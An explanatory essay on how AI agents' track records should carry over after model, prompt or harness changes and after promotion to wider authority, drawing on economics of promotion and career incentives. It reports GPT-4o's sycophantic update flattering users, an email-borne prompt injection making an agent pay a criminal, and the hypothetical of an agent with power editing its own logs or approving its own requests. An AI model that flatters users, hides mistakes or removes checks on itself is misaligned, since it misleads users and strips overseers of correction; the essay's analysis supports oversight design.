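In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) lists the parts of an agent that may change: the model, prompt, tools, memory, learned skills and "harness", the software that runs the model and connects it to everything else. Under Shajari's scheme, an agent does not keep its authority after such a change just because its name and credentials are the same. Shajari also distinguishes whether evidence is still valid from whether it applies to the agent and its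 conditions as they are now. For example, a log of 3,000 correct refunds can be genuine but come from a version of the agent that has since been replaced.

### Changing one part at a time

Suppose a refund agent has decided 3,000 varied refunds by itself, and staff later checked them all and found no failures. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate is probably below 0.1 percent. The company then changes only one thing.

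| Change | How much of the record survives | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh instance | Nearly all, unless the old instance had learned on the job | The weights, instructions and tools are the same |
| New system prompt (the model's standing instructions) | Unknown until someone tests it | A single added instruction can change conduct |
| Added memory | Most at first, less as the memory fills | Stored material affects later decisions |
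| New tool | Most of it for the old tasks, none for the new tool | The agent has had no chance to misuse the tool |
| New model version | Unknown until someone tests it, even for familiar tasks | Training can change any behavior |
| Different operator | The evidence of skill, but less of the evidence about results | The customers, rules and checks are different |

An agent's record is worth more than a person's in only one case, when a new instance takes over. A good clerk's record is no evidence about her replacement, but a new instance has the same weights that produced the 3,000 refunds. It still won't behave identically, because models usually choose their words partly at random. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites early measurements by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found that the same model version gave different answers to 2.8 percent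 of repeated questions in one case and 7.0 percent in another.

A human clerk takes what she has learned into her new job. After 3,000 refunds, she knows which supplier bills twice and which excuses tend to be false. Neither an AI instance without memory nor the copy that replaces it has learned any of this. A company that promotes the agent is therefore promoting a beginner, though it has good evidence of how well that beginner performs. It is also promoting every copy at once, with whatever faults they share.

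When an agent learns through memory, its track record depends partly on what it has stored. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes a small experiment with an agent whose self-description emphasized caution. The experimenter replaced that description with one that emphasized quick, decisive answers, let the agent accumulate memories, and then restored the original. The agent did not return to its earlier behavior, according to the model that scored its answers. So a company that reverses a bad edit to an agent's instructions may also have to clear what the agent stored in the meantime.

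An instance with no memory can still inherit work from earlier instances through the notes and other files they leave behind. In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) traced files through 45 sessions with coding agents and found 24 pairs in which a later session used an earlier one's work, typically more than a week afterward.

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes testing which part of an agent its conduct depends on by running the same model with and without the material stored outside it, then repeating the comparison with a new model. A difference counts as a change only if it is larger than the variation between repeated runs of the original agent. If conduct depends on the model regardless of what the stored material contains, transferring the memory to a new model won't preserve the record.

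### Documented changes of behavior

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company changed the system prompt that Sunday night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

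The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Results on OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. In the previous section's terms, the evidence of the model's ability was still good, but something closer to integrity had changed.

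GPT-4o also kept its name through five major updates that OpenAI made to its personality and helpfulness in less than a year, so a long record under that name could include the conduct of several different models. Chen, Zaharia and Zou had already found large changes on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

An agent can also get worse when its model has not changed. In the spring of 2026, users complained about Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI developer Anthropic. The programmer Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, notes that the faults were in the harness, not the models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning on March 4 to shorten waiting times. On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept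 deleting the agent's earlier reasoning, which made the agent seem forgetful. On April 16, it added an instruction to be less wordy, which hurt the quality of the code in combination with other prompt changes. The company removed the instruction four days later.

Anthropic's staff and tests did not reproduce the problems at first. InfoQ (2026) reports that employees were using different builds from the public, and that the tests were too narrow to detect a 3 percent drop in quality. A company needs about 1,800 separate tasks on each version to have an 80 percent chance of noticing that an agent's success rate has fallen from 90 to 87 percent.

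Past updates are also a poor guide to the next one. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared successive versions of models that grade essays. All five updates changed how severely the models graded, but the direction and size of the change varied, even within one model family. A company that uses a model to grade its agent's work therefore has to track the versions of both, because an update to the grader can change the agent's record even when the agent stays the same.

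A model's behavior can change without any announcement. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an effect that appeared in all eight runs with a dated version of GPT-4o in May 2026 and in none of eight identical runs in June. The paper calls a silent model update the only plausible explanation, but the software that runs the model could also be responsible. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a Claude model used extended reasoning in 59 percent of runs in June and in all runs later, although Anthropic says it keeps that model's weights and configuration fixed. The paper concludes that fixed weights do not guarantee fixed behavior. A company that records only the model's name can miss such changes, so it should also rerun a few standard cases regularly.

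### Restart, carry over or discount

The strictest policy is to restart the record after a model update. *Recursive Governance* (2026) would suspend an agent as soon as its model changed and reinstate it only after it passed validation again, with no waivers for agents in the paper's first two risk tiers. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026), a proposal for networks in which agents advertise their skills, would likewise make earlier evidence expire when the model behind an advertisement changed. Restarting is safe, but if a trial takes three months and the developer updates the model every two, the agent will never finish it. The company may also postpone a security update to avoid losing the record.

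Carrying the whole record over avoids that problem but assumes that nothing important has changed. Sato's Progressive Trust draft has this effect because it attaches the score to an agent's identifier in a registry, and neither the first version, from May, nor the September 2026 version has a rule for a change of model. An operator could therefore replace the weights and keep the score. The September version does restart the record when software obtains a new "workload identity", the credential that identifies it to other systems, even if the weights are the same.

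Sato's scores fade toward a neutral value when an agent is inactive, with half-lives of 30 to 60 days. That makes some sense, since customers and fraudsters may change while the agent is idle. But being idle doesn't change a model's weights, and a busy agent that gets a new model keeps its old score until new results change it.

The compromise is to discount the old record by counting each earlier case as a fraction of a new one. With a weight w between 0 and 1, and no failures before or after the update, the upper limit on the failure rate becomes about:

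3 / (w × old cases + new cases)

For the agent with 3,000 clean refunds, the choice of weight makes a large difference.

| Weight on old cases | Limit just after the update | Limit after 500 new clean refunds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (restart) | none | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.38% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.15% |
| 1 (carry over) | 0.1% | 0.09% |

The formula is simple, but it treats an update as if it only made the old record smaller. An update can leave most of an agent's conduct unchanged and alter one part a great deal. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports trying a few tasks by hand on several Claude versions. Database and login functions stayed stable, but tasks with a required data format often went wrong.

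Suppose an update has a 90 percent chance of leaving an agent's refund decisions unchanged and a 10 percent chance of making it fail on 5 percent of them. The expected failure rate is then at least 0.5 percent, although a weight of 0.9 would put the upper limit at 0.11 percent. If the agent then handles 100 refunds without error in a new trial, the chance that it has this fault falls below one in 1,000. The trial would almost certainly miss a new fault that appears only once in 10,000 refunds.

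A company could try to base the weight on a measurement. *RADE* (2026) suggests running the old and new versions on the same requests and calculating the share on which they choose different outcomes, such as answering, declining, or referring the case to a person:

D = probability that the old and new outcomes differ

Suppose the two versions differ on 20 of 1,000 old refund requests, so D is 2 percent. If the old version handled all 1,000 correctly, the new one could be wrong on as many as 20, a failure rate 20 times the old limit. All 20 might also be among the 40 attempts at fraud, which would mean the new version handles half of those attempts differently. A D of 2 percent therefore doesn't justify giving the old record a weight of 0.98.

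Reading the 20 cases is more useful. If the new outcome is acceptable in each, and the other 980 decisions match the old ones in every detail that matters, the new version has a clean record on all 1,000. Its upper limit is then 0.3 percent, and staff had to judge only 20 cases. *RADE* warns that D misses changes within an outcome, so the company also has to compare details such as the amounts paid. It cannot safely rerun only the cases it expects to go wrong, because *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that a signal that worked fairly well for one update of the Qwen models did much worse on the next.

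A company can have a new version of an agent redo its predecessor's last 1,000 cases in an hour, which no new employee could do, so restarting an agent's record can be much easier than restarting a person's. The company then needs to rely on the old version's discounted record mainly for work it can't replay, such as long conversations in which the customer reacts to what the agent writes. Replaying cases is also weaker evidence if the developer trained the new version on them.

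### Aircraft designs and software "proven in use"

Aviation regulators already distinguish a design from its copies. A type certificate approves an aircraft's design, so the manufacturer doesn't have to repeat the whole test program for every aircraft it builds, but each aircraft still needs its own certificate of airworthiness. If the manufacturer changes the design, it has to show that the change and whatever it affects meet the rules. It needs a new type certificate only if the change is extensive enough.

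It is hard to know what a change affects. Regulators approved the Boeing 737 MAX as a change to a design from the 1960s, but its flight-control software was new, so decades of flights in earlier 737s were no evidence about it. The software could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor, and it contributed to crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people.

Instances of a model are like aircraft built to an approved design, but they are even closer copies because their weights are identical. Model updates are harder to handle than new aircraft parts. Engineers can usually trace which systems a new part affects, though they sometimes get it wrong. No one can yet list the behaviors that a round of training will affect. OpenAI tested its changes to GPT-4o individually, and problems appeared when it combined them.

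IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics and software, lets a supplier use a component's operating history in place of some evidence about how it was developed. To count as "proven in use", the component must have a restricted, clearly specified function, and its past conditions of use must be close to the new ones. A general-purpose model with a dozen tools does not meet the first requirement. A refund agent that can only approve, refuse or refer a request comes closer to meeting it, as long as the company treats every change to the agent's model, prompt or tools as a change to the component.

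### Shedding a bad record

An agent's owner may want to keep a good record after an update, but will be happy to lose a bad one. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a similar problem among people online. If a new name is free, someone can cheat, drop the name and return as a newcomer. Communities can protect themselves by distrusting all newcomers until they prove trustworthy, but this penalizes honest newcomers for other people's cheating. The alternatives include charging for entry or giving each person an identifier they can't replace.

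*Tempting the Agent* (2026) applies this reasoning to markets for AI agents. After misconduct, an agent that keeps its identity has a lower reputation score but still has its long history. If it takes a new identity, it loses both the lowered score and the history. An agent with a long, mostly good record therefore gives up a lot by changing identity, while one that has barely started gives up almost nothing.

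Sato's draft recommends a starting score of 0.5 out of 1, so an agent whose score has fallen to 0.3 would raise it by starting again under a new identity. It would then need 20 sessions before a promotion, but those might take only a morning. A vendor can also reset the score by relaunching a failed product under another name, without any cunning on the agent's part.

Agent identifiers could make it harder to escape a bad record by starting a new instance. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues propose giving each instance of an AI system an identifier linked to information about it, much as an aviation authority can identify a particular Boeing 747 and look up what it knows about other 747s. A customer could then connect a new instance to incidents involving earlier ones. According to shuji-bonji's *Agent Identity*, the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for digital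 identity, describes tokens that could state an agent's model, provider and version. *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), an Internet-Draft, would tie identities to hardware and start agents without such hardware at a lower level of trust. Buying new hardware would then work like an entry fee, although the hardware identifies the machine rather than the model.

A version label also depends on the honesty of whoever writes it. A cryptographic fingerprint of the weights is harder to fake, and it would stop a vendor from passing off a new model as the one that earned a clean record. But it would not stop a vendor from escaping a bad record, because even slight retraining produces a new fingerprint. To prevent that, the identifier has to include a company or person who can't easily take on a new identity.

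A clean record should therefore apply only to the exact configuration that earned it and to whatever the company has confirmed by replaying cases. A bad record should carry over to the developer's later versions until the developer shows that it has corrected the fault. A developer that has already corrected it will face some undeserved suspicion in the meantime, but it can shorten that time by testing the new version on the cases the old one got wrong and on varied new cases of the same kind.

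## Promotion into a different job: the Peter principle and distribution shift

An agent with a clean record can fail after a promotion, even if its configuration hasn't changed, because the job is new. In their satirical 1969 book *The Peter Principle*, Laurence Peter and Raymond Hull claimed that "in a hierarchy, every employee tends to rise to his level of incompetence." For example, a firm promotes a good mechanic to foreman and, if he is a good foreman, to manager. If he is a bad manager, he isn't promoted again and stays in that job.

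There are three common explanations for why people do worse after a promotion. The new job may need different skills. The person may have done well before the promotion through luck that didn't last. Or they may have worked hard to win the promotion and then eased off. *The Peter Principle* (Lazear, 2003), an economics paper named after the book, shows that these explanations lead to different predictions about the people the firm passes over.

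| Explanation | People the firm promotes | People it passes over |
|---|---|---|
| The new job needs other skills | Less able than they were in the old job | No change |
| Good luck ran out | Do worse | Do better |
| Effort falls once the contest is over | Do worse | Do worse |

These predictions are hard to check in practice. Someone who has just missed a promotion may lose heart, which would hide any improvement.

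### Luck and the promotion standard

In Lazear's model, a worker's performance is the sum of a lasting ability and a temporary part, which can be luck or an error in measuring her work. The firm sees only the total and promotes everyone above some standard. Good luck helped some of those people over it, so as a group they were luckier than average. Their luck in the next period will be average, so their performance will fall even though nobody has become less able. Lazear compares this to promoting everyone who tosses three heads in a row, when seven out of eight of them will fail to do it again.

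If ability and luck both follow a bell curve, the expected ability of someone with a given score is:

expected ability = observed performance × variance of ability / (variance of ability + variance of luck)

Suppose an employee's performance is the sum of her ability and luck, which vary equally. If she performs two units above average, her expected ability is one unit above average. Suppose also that the new job needs a different ability, which varies as much as the old one and has a correlation of 0.5 with it. Her expected ability in the new job is then only half a unit above average, a quarter of her original lead in performance.

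Firms can allow for luck by raising the standard for promotion. In one of Lazear's examples, the harder job suits only people whose ability is at least two units above average. If luck varies as much as ability, the firm should promote only people who perform about four units above average, but the right standard falls to only slightly above two if luck varies much less.

Lazear therefore doesn't take a decline after promotion as a sign that the firm made a mistake. If the firm sets the right standard for promotion, the people it promotes do worse than before but are still good enough for the job. He adds that firms would demote more people if their promotions were usually wrong. This argument is weakened because managers who avoid dismissing people probably avoid demoting them too. Lazear also finds that the effect of luck appears under every promotion rule, whereas the loss of effort depends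 on how the firm pays people.

Luck is the easiest of the three problems to solve with an AI agent. If luck and ability contribute equally to the variance in a single result, luck accounts for only 1 percent of the variance in an average over 99 independent cases, which an agent can complete quickly. But a longer record doesn't make up for the difference between the old job and the new one. After an agent has handled a million $50 refunds, a company may know its skill at $50 refunds almost perfectly and still have to guess how well it will negotiate with suppliers.

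### Star sellers as managers

Sales is a good place to look for this problem because a firm can measure selling fairly well and managing a sales team is different work. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) used records from a company whose software calculates sales staff's pay. The records covered 38,843 workers at 131 US firms between 2005 and 2011, and 1,553 of those workers became managers.

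Benson and colleagues measured a manager's "value added" by following workers who changed managers and comparing each worker's sales under different managers. They adjusted for the worker's time in the job and for changes that affected the whole firm that month. A manager had high value added if people tended to sell more under her than under others. Total team sales would be a poor measure of a manager because some managers inherit talented teams.

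A worker with twice the sales of a colleague was 32 percent more likely to become a manager in a given month. But among workers who became managers, those with twice the earlier sales had subordinates who each sold 6.1 percent less. For a typical team of five, that is almost a third of one person's sales. The estimate narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level. For managers who took over people they hadn't worked with before, the effect is slightly stronger and is significant at that level.

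Luck alone would make star sellers less impressive as managers than their sales suggested, but it can't easily explain why they were worse than weaker sellers. Selection could explain it, because a firm that promotes a mediocre seller has probably noticed something else about her, such as patience with beginners. The mediocre sellers it didn't promote might have been terrible managers.

Benson and colleagues therefore looked at borderline promotions. When a firm promotes many people in the same month, some of them would have been passed over in a quieter month. Among these borderline candidates, those from the top third of sellers made worse managers than those from the bottom third, and the difference was statistically significant. The two groups should have done about equally well if firms had chosen only for managerial promise, so the firms had accepted less of it from people who sold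 a lot. Benson and colleagues estimate that choosing purely for managerial quality would have raised managers' average value added by 30 percent.

The firms' records also showed who had shared sales credit with colleagues. People who had shared credit with more colleagues seemed to become better managers than those who always sold alone, yet firms were more likely to promote those who sold alone. This part of the evidence is weaker, and the link between collaboration and good management was not statistically significant in every test. Still, it suggests checking the old record for the skill the new job needs, even if that skill was only a small part of the old job.

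The firms may have had good reasons to promote their star sellers anyway. The chance of promotion encourages everyone else to sell, and sales figures are harder to dispute or fake than a manager's opinion of someone's potential. If firms began rewarding collaboration, staff could add colleagues' names to deals they had closed alone. Benson and colleagues found that firms gave sales less weight when managers led larger teams or when the firm already paid people strongly for performance. We would expect this if firms knew that star sellers could make poor managers and accepted that when the incentive was worth more.

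This defense is much weaker for AI agents. Refund staff won't work harder because a software agent got a higher spending limit, so a company can decide whether to promote the agent based only on how well it is likely to do the new job. The people who built the agent may see its promotion as a prize for themselves, which is a reason to let someone else decide.

### Would it be better to promote at random?

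If ability in the old job did not predict ability in the new one, promoting the best performers could even be harmful. In *The Peter Principle Revisited*, Pluchino, Rapisarda and Garofalo (2009) simulated a firm of 160 people on six levels, with 81 at the bottom and one at the top. Each person had a competence score from 1 to 10. People left at age 60 or if their score was below 4, and the firm filled each vacancy from the level below. The firm's efficiency was the sum of everyone's competence scores, with higher levels weighted more.

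The simulation used two assumptions about competence after promotion. In one, people kept their old score, give or take a point. In the other, which Pluchino and colleagues call the Peter hypothesis, each promoted person got a new score at random. The table shows how the firm's efficiency changed in the long run.

| Whom the firm promotes | Competence carries over | New competence is random |
|---|---|---|
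| The best | +9% | −10% |
| The worst | −5% | +12% |
| Anyone, at random | +2% | +1% |
| A random mix of the best (47%) and the worst | +1.5% | +1.5% |

Pluchino and colleagues recommend random promotion, or the random mix, to firms that don't know which assumption is true. Those are the only rules in the table that never produce a loss. But a firm that thought the two assumptions equally likely and cared only about the average result should promote its worst people, for an average gain of 3.5 percent. Few managers would accept that advice, and the model is not a strong reason to accept it.

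The odd results follow almost directly from the random scores. Promoting the best worker takes her out of a job she does well and puts her in one where her expected performance is only average. The firm loses very little by moving its worst worker, who may do better in the new job. The simulated workers also don't react to the promotion rule. In a real firm that promoted its worst performers, ambitious people would soon start making mistakes on purpose.

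Pluchino and colleagues (2011) later reported in *Efficient Promotion Strategies in Hierarchical Organizations* that their results held in a more realistic organization. That added realism doesn't establish how much competence carries over from one job to the next, which later simulations suggest matters a great deal. Rajguru, Churchill and Graham (2025) describe two of these simulations in *The Peter Principle Revisited*. Fetta and colleagues found that promoting the best people could give the highest efficiency when competence in the two jobs was not independent. Farias and colleagues found the same when people learned their new jobs quickly enough.

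Rajguru and colleagues' own simulation replaces the single score with four, for technical skill, management, compliance and soft skills, and each job weights them differently. A worker might score 0.9 on technical skill, 0.5 on soft skills and 0.3 on the other two. The bottom job is 90 percent technical and 10 percent soft skills, so her performance there is 0.86. If the job two levels up is 50 percent management, 30 percent compliance and 20 percent soft skills, her performance falls to 0.34. On a career ladder where that job is still 65 percent technical, it falls only to 0.71.

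In this simulation, performance fell most after merit-based promotion into very different jobs. Training helped, and so did returning people to their old jobs if their performance dropped by 5 percent or more. The simulated firm saw every drop immediately, but a company that gives an agent a $10 million limit may not see the drop until the money is gone.

### When an agent's work changes

A promotion can change an agent's work in several ways at once. The tasks may get longer. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, the steps are independent and it never corrects itself, it will finish a ten-step task without a mistake about 90 percent of the time, but a hundred-step task only about 37 percent of the time. The agent may also get new tools, and combining two tools can create dangers that neither had alone. An agent that reads customers' emails and can also move money may send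 money to a criminal who hid an instruction in an email.

Higher limits also attract different people. Suppose one in 1,000 requests for a $50 refund is fraudulent and the agent misses a fifth of the frauds. It then makes one bad payment in every 5,000 requests, which costs the company about a cent per request, and its record accurately reflects this. The company raises the limit to $5,000, which attracts more thieves, and now one request in 50 is an attempt to steal the full amount. Even if the agent is just as good at spotting fraud, it will make one bad payment in every 250 requests, at a cost of $20 per request. It will probably do worse, since people who steal $5,000 at a time are likely to prepare better forgeries.

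A company can partly correct for a change in the mix of cases. Suppose an agent has handled 1,000 refunds without a failure, and ten of them were disputed charges. The upper limit on its overall failure rate is 0.3 percent, but the limit for disputed charges alone is 26 percent because the record includes only ten. If half the cases in the new job are disputed charges, the agent could fail on as many as 13 percent of its new cases without contradicting its record. More ordinary cases in the record would barely lower that figure. If the old job had no disputed charges, the record sets no limit on the failure rate for them.

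There is still little direct evidence of how agents perform outside their test settings. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) ran a small pilot in which a model answered professional questions in the manner of an expert. A second model scored the answers from 0 to 1 on six qualities. The average score was 0.957 on familiar topics and fell only to 0.930 on a new topic in the same profession.

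The average made the problem look smaller than it was. On the new topic, the model scored 0.770 for giving a clear, realistic next step and 0.870 for staying within safe bounds, so the other four qualities must have averaged about 0.985. The model still sounded like the expert, but its advice was less useful. Weber and Taneja then switched to a method that can combine several draft answers, which raised the next-step score to 0.905 and brought the average back to 0.957.

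Weber and Taneja used only 40 prompts to test the system on the new topic and didn't check for statistical significance. They work for the company behind the system, and they present the test as an illustration rather than a general result. The test also changed only the topic, not the agent's authority. It is a good reason to check several kinds of performance separately after a promotion, but it can't show how much performance usually drops after one.

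### The King Lear problem

Power may also change how people behave. In Shakespeare's *King Lear*, the king divides his kingdom between the two daughters who flatter him most, and they turn against him once they have it. He could not have learned while he was king how they would treat a father who had given up his power.

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes about risks from AI, describes the "King Lear problem", named after the play. An AI system may really be well behaved while people are in control, but it might not stay that way if AI systems were in control. Karnofsky separates this from the "Lance Armstrong problem", named after the cyclist who hid his drug use, in which an AI system only appears to behave well. The King Lear problem can arise without deception. A junior official may sincerely believe that power won't corrupt her and be wrong, and a test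 that catches liars would not detect this.

An agent's record in the lower position contains no cases in which it had power over its overseers. With zero cases, the formula for a clean record gives an upper limit of 100 percent on the agent's failure rate in that situation, however many ordinary tasks it has done.

Agents usually gain power gradually, and in most promotions their past conduct should be a decent guide to what they will do next. If an agent's refund limit rises from $50 to $100, for example, it will probably handle the larger refunds much as it handled the smaller ones. But some promotions remove a check on the agent. It might get permission to edit its own logs, approve its own requests or give other agents access. If its good conduct depended on somebody being able to correct it, that conduct could change at this step, and the company would have lost some of its means of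 noticing.

### Granting one skill at a time

A company can give an agent more authority without promoting it to a whole new job. Under Weber and Taneja's scheme, an agent earns authority separately for each skill, just as a salesperson who is good with contracts could get more authority over contracts without getting a team to manage. This is a good answer to the Peter principle as long as the agent will use each skill on the same kind of case as before.

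Granting skills separately works less well when skills combine. An agent may have a clean record at looking up customer files and another at sending emails, but together those permissions let it email a customer's file to a thief. Ten skills make 45 pairs, and the agent may never have used most of them together. Granting skills separately also doesn't solve the King Lear problem, because a hundred small permissions can add up to a great deal of power even if none of them looks like a promotion.

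### Trying out the higher job

An employer can give a candidate for manager a few exercises, but it can't put her through 3,000 imaginary months in charge of a team. A company can do something close to that with an AI agent, by giving a copy of it a $5,000 limit, fake money and a crowd of simulated customers, some of them dishonest. Because this imitates the new job, it tests whether the agent has the different skills that job requires more directly than any record from the old job can.

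The company should test the simulation as well as the agent. It can simulate the agent's current job first and compare the results with the real record. If the agent makes one bad payment per 5,000 simulated requests but one per 1,000 real requests, the simulated customers are too easy. Even a simulation that passes this test may be inaccurate for the higher job, because the company knows that job's customers less well.

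The company can also have the agent decide real $5,000 requests while only a clerk's decisions count. But fraudsters will still be trying to fool the clerk, and will start looking for the agent's weaknesses only when its decisions move money. It therefore makes sense for the clerk to keep approving payments after the promotion until the agent has a record against people who are trying to fool it.

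Power is harder to simulate than refunds. An agent that realizes the money is fake also knows it has no real control over anyone. To learn how it would behave with power, the company would have to convince it that it had some, and a more capable agent is probably harder to fool. The test could still reveal a serious fault with little harm done, for example if the agent deletes its simulated logs to hide a mistake. Even after a good result, the company can raise the agent's real refund limit and still not let it edit its logs.

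## Career concerns and the last period: incentives that keep employees honest

When a promotion removes a check on an agent, its conduct depends on whatever else restrains it. For employees, much of that restraint comes from what they could later gain or lose. A bookkeeper who steals risks her job, her references and perhaps her pension, while one who does good work can hope for a raise. These incentives weaken as a career nears its end, and employers have found ways to strengthen them. It is much less clear that any of these incentives could work on software that stops running when its task is done.

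### Working for a later employer's good opinion

Shareholders in a large company usually own shares in many others, so few of them have much reason to watch any one company's managers. *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm* (Fama, 1980) argues that managers still have a reason to serve shareholders, because employers use past results to set future pay. A bad year may not reduce a manager's current pay, but it lowers what he can earn later. Under favorable conditions, the pay he loses eventually adds up to the full cost of his slacking, so he gains nothing from it.

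The economist Bengt Holmström examined this reasoning in a 1982 paper, which a journal reprinted in 1999, and found that it holds only under narrow conditions. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, corrected some of the paper's mathematics but found that its results stayed qualitatively the same. Holmström's model starts from a simple sum:

output = ability + effort + noise

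Nobody, including the manager, knows her ability at the start. Employers see her output, but not how much of it came from effort or luck. They compete to hire her, so each period they pay her in advance the value of the output they expect. Her only reason to work hard in period one is that high output will make employers think she is more able and pay her more in period two.

In a career of two periods, she keeps adding effort until the cost to her of producing one more dollar of output reaches:

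β × h_ε / (h_0 + h_ε)

Here β is what a dollar of next period's pay is worth to her now, h_0 is the precision of employers' first estimate of her ability, and h_ε is the precision of the noise. Precision is one divided by the variance. The fraction is Lazear's allowance for luck, written with precisions instead of variances. It is how much one more dollar of output raises employers' estimate of her ability.

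Suppose β is 0.9 and ability varies as much as luck. The formula gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so she stops when another dollar of output would take 45 cents' worth of effort. Extra effort would be worthwhile until it took a full dollar's worth. If luck varies four times as much as ability, she stops at 18 cents.

Employers know that the employee has a reason to work hard in period one, and they allow for it when they judge her ability. She still has to do the work, because if she did less, they would mistake her low output for low ability. In period two, no later pay depends on her output, so her effort falls to zero. Since most people do some work for its own sake, zero is best understood here as no effort beyond that amount.

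### Why the incentive fades

The incentive weakens over a longer career. Employers learn more about the manager each year, so the latest result matters less, and she has fewer years left to benefit from a better reputation. The table covers a ten-year career under the same assumptions, with β at 0.9 and ability varying as much as luck.

| Year of career | Value to her of producing one more dollar of output |
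|---|---|
| 1 | $1.35 |
| 3 | $0.78 |
| 5 | $0.49 |
| 7 | $0.28 |
| 9 | $0.09 |
| 10 | $0 |

In year one, she gains more than a dollar from a dollar of extra output, so she works harder than is worthwhile. Fama thought young economists would recognize this, since the quality of one article can affect their reputations by more than the article is worth to its publisher. By year nine, with one year of pay ahead, she gains only 9 cents. Someone in the first year of a two-year career also has one year of pay ahead but gains 45 cents, because employers don't have eight earlier results to judge that person by.

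A long record has less effect if ability keeps changing, because employers then keep needing new information. Kahn and Lange found such changes among managers at one firm, and Fama's example assumes them. Ignoring interest, each dollar of output in his example eventually adds a full dollar to later pay, but this takes longer when output is noisier. With little noise, 50 cents might arrive the next year and 97 cents within five years. With a lot of noise, it might be 10 cents the next year and only 41 cents within five, which is too slow to discipline a manager who retires by then. Fama acknowledged this limit, and also that the gain from "outright theft" can exceed any loss of future pay.

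Theft also differs from slack work because people treat one proven theft as much stronger evidence than one honest day, whereas Holmström's model treats good and bad surprises alike. A long record therefore does little to protect a thief, and the incentive to stay honest can outlast the incentive to work hard, though it too eventually runs out. Suppose a bookkeeper earns $10,000 a year more than she could elsewhere, and has an even chance of losing the job if she steals. With ten years left, stealing would cost her $50,000 on average, so she would pass up a chance to take $20,000. With less than four years left, it would cost her less than $20,000 on average, so she would gain by stealing.

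### The last period, and the years before it

The problem can spread backward from the last year. Suppose everyone knows that a selfish bookkeeper will retire after ten years, and that she is honest only so that her employer will trust her with the books the following year. In year ten there is no following year to protect, so she will steal. Her employer can predict this and will take the books away before year ten, however she behaves in year nine. Honesty in year nine then no longer helps her keep the books, so she will steal that year too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Economists call this reasoning from the last step back to the first *backward induction*.

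One reason selfish employees don't steal from the start is that their employer doesn't know who is selfish. In 1982, the economists Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showed that even a small chance of facing a cooperative opponent can keep selfish players cooperating for most of a long game. A dishonest bookkeeper benefits from being mistaken for an honest one, and her first theft would end that, so she acts honestly until near the end of her employment. The employer benefits in the meantime, but years of good conduct may reveal little about what a bookkeeper will do in her last year.

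Employers can also delay part of an employee's pay. Becker and Stigler proposed in 1974 that an employee in a position of trust should post a bond when she starts. She would receive interest on it each year and get the money back at retirement, unless her employer had dismissed her for misconduct. Few people could afford a large bond, and an employer might invent misconduct to keep it. Lazear argued in 1979 that firms can get much the same effect by paying people less than they produce when young and more when old. A worker fired for poor performance then loses higher later wages or a pension, as Gibbons explains in *Incentives and Careers in Organizations* (1996). Overpaid older workers have little reason to leave, which was Lazear's explanation for mandatory retirement.

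The size of a bond or pension limits how much authority it can make safe to grant. If an employee caught stealing would lose a $50,000 pension, and auditors catch half of all thefts, her expected loss from stealing is $25,000. That should discourage her from taking $5,000 but not from diverting a $10 million contract.

A third method is to pay directly for results. In *Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns*, Gibbons and Murphy (1991) argue that a contract should make up for whatever incentive the career no longer provides, so pay should depend most strongly on current results just before retirement. They found support for this in how closely chief executives' pay followed their companies' share prices. The economist Sherwin Rosen also argued that pay should shift toward current performance as executives age.

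Bonuses have limits too. A cautious employee won't want her whole income to depend on luck, so the best contract usually gives her less than the full value of her extra output. Gibbons points out that a bonus for reaching a target gives her no reason for further effort once she has reached it. Promotion after 250 good cases has the same weakness if later cases count toward nothing. A bonus based on profits can also encourage someone to misstate them.

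Executives do seem to behave differently near the end of their tenure. In 1991, the accounting researchers Dechow and Sloan found that chief executives in research-intensive industries spent less on research and development in their final years in office. Those who owned more of their company's shares made smaller cuts. This fits the theory well, since research reduces profits now and usually brings returns under a successor. But cutting research is legal and sometimes sensible, so the study shows a shorter horizon rather than dishonesty. Conduct also changed with incentives at the Italian bank, where absence jumped after probation ended.

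### What an agent has to lose

Suppose a retailer starts a new instance of its refund agent for each customer and ends it once the refund is settled. The instance has no bank account and won't exist later to spend a bonus. A manager could promise it a $200 tip in the prompt, and this might change its answers, because the model learned from text written by people who like tips. But the promise would then affect the agent through its wording, as "be careful" might, rather than as pay.

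An agent's reputation belongs to its configuration. If one instance pays a thief, the retailer may trust the next 10,000 instances less, but that instance will no longer exist. In Holmström's formula, β for that instance is zero, so its incentive is zero from the start. Even if the agent had some stake in the configuration's record, one more good result would hardly matter after 3,000 clean refunds. Under the table's assumptions, another dollar of output would raise the estimate of the agent's ability by about a thirtieth of a cent.

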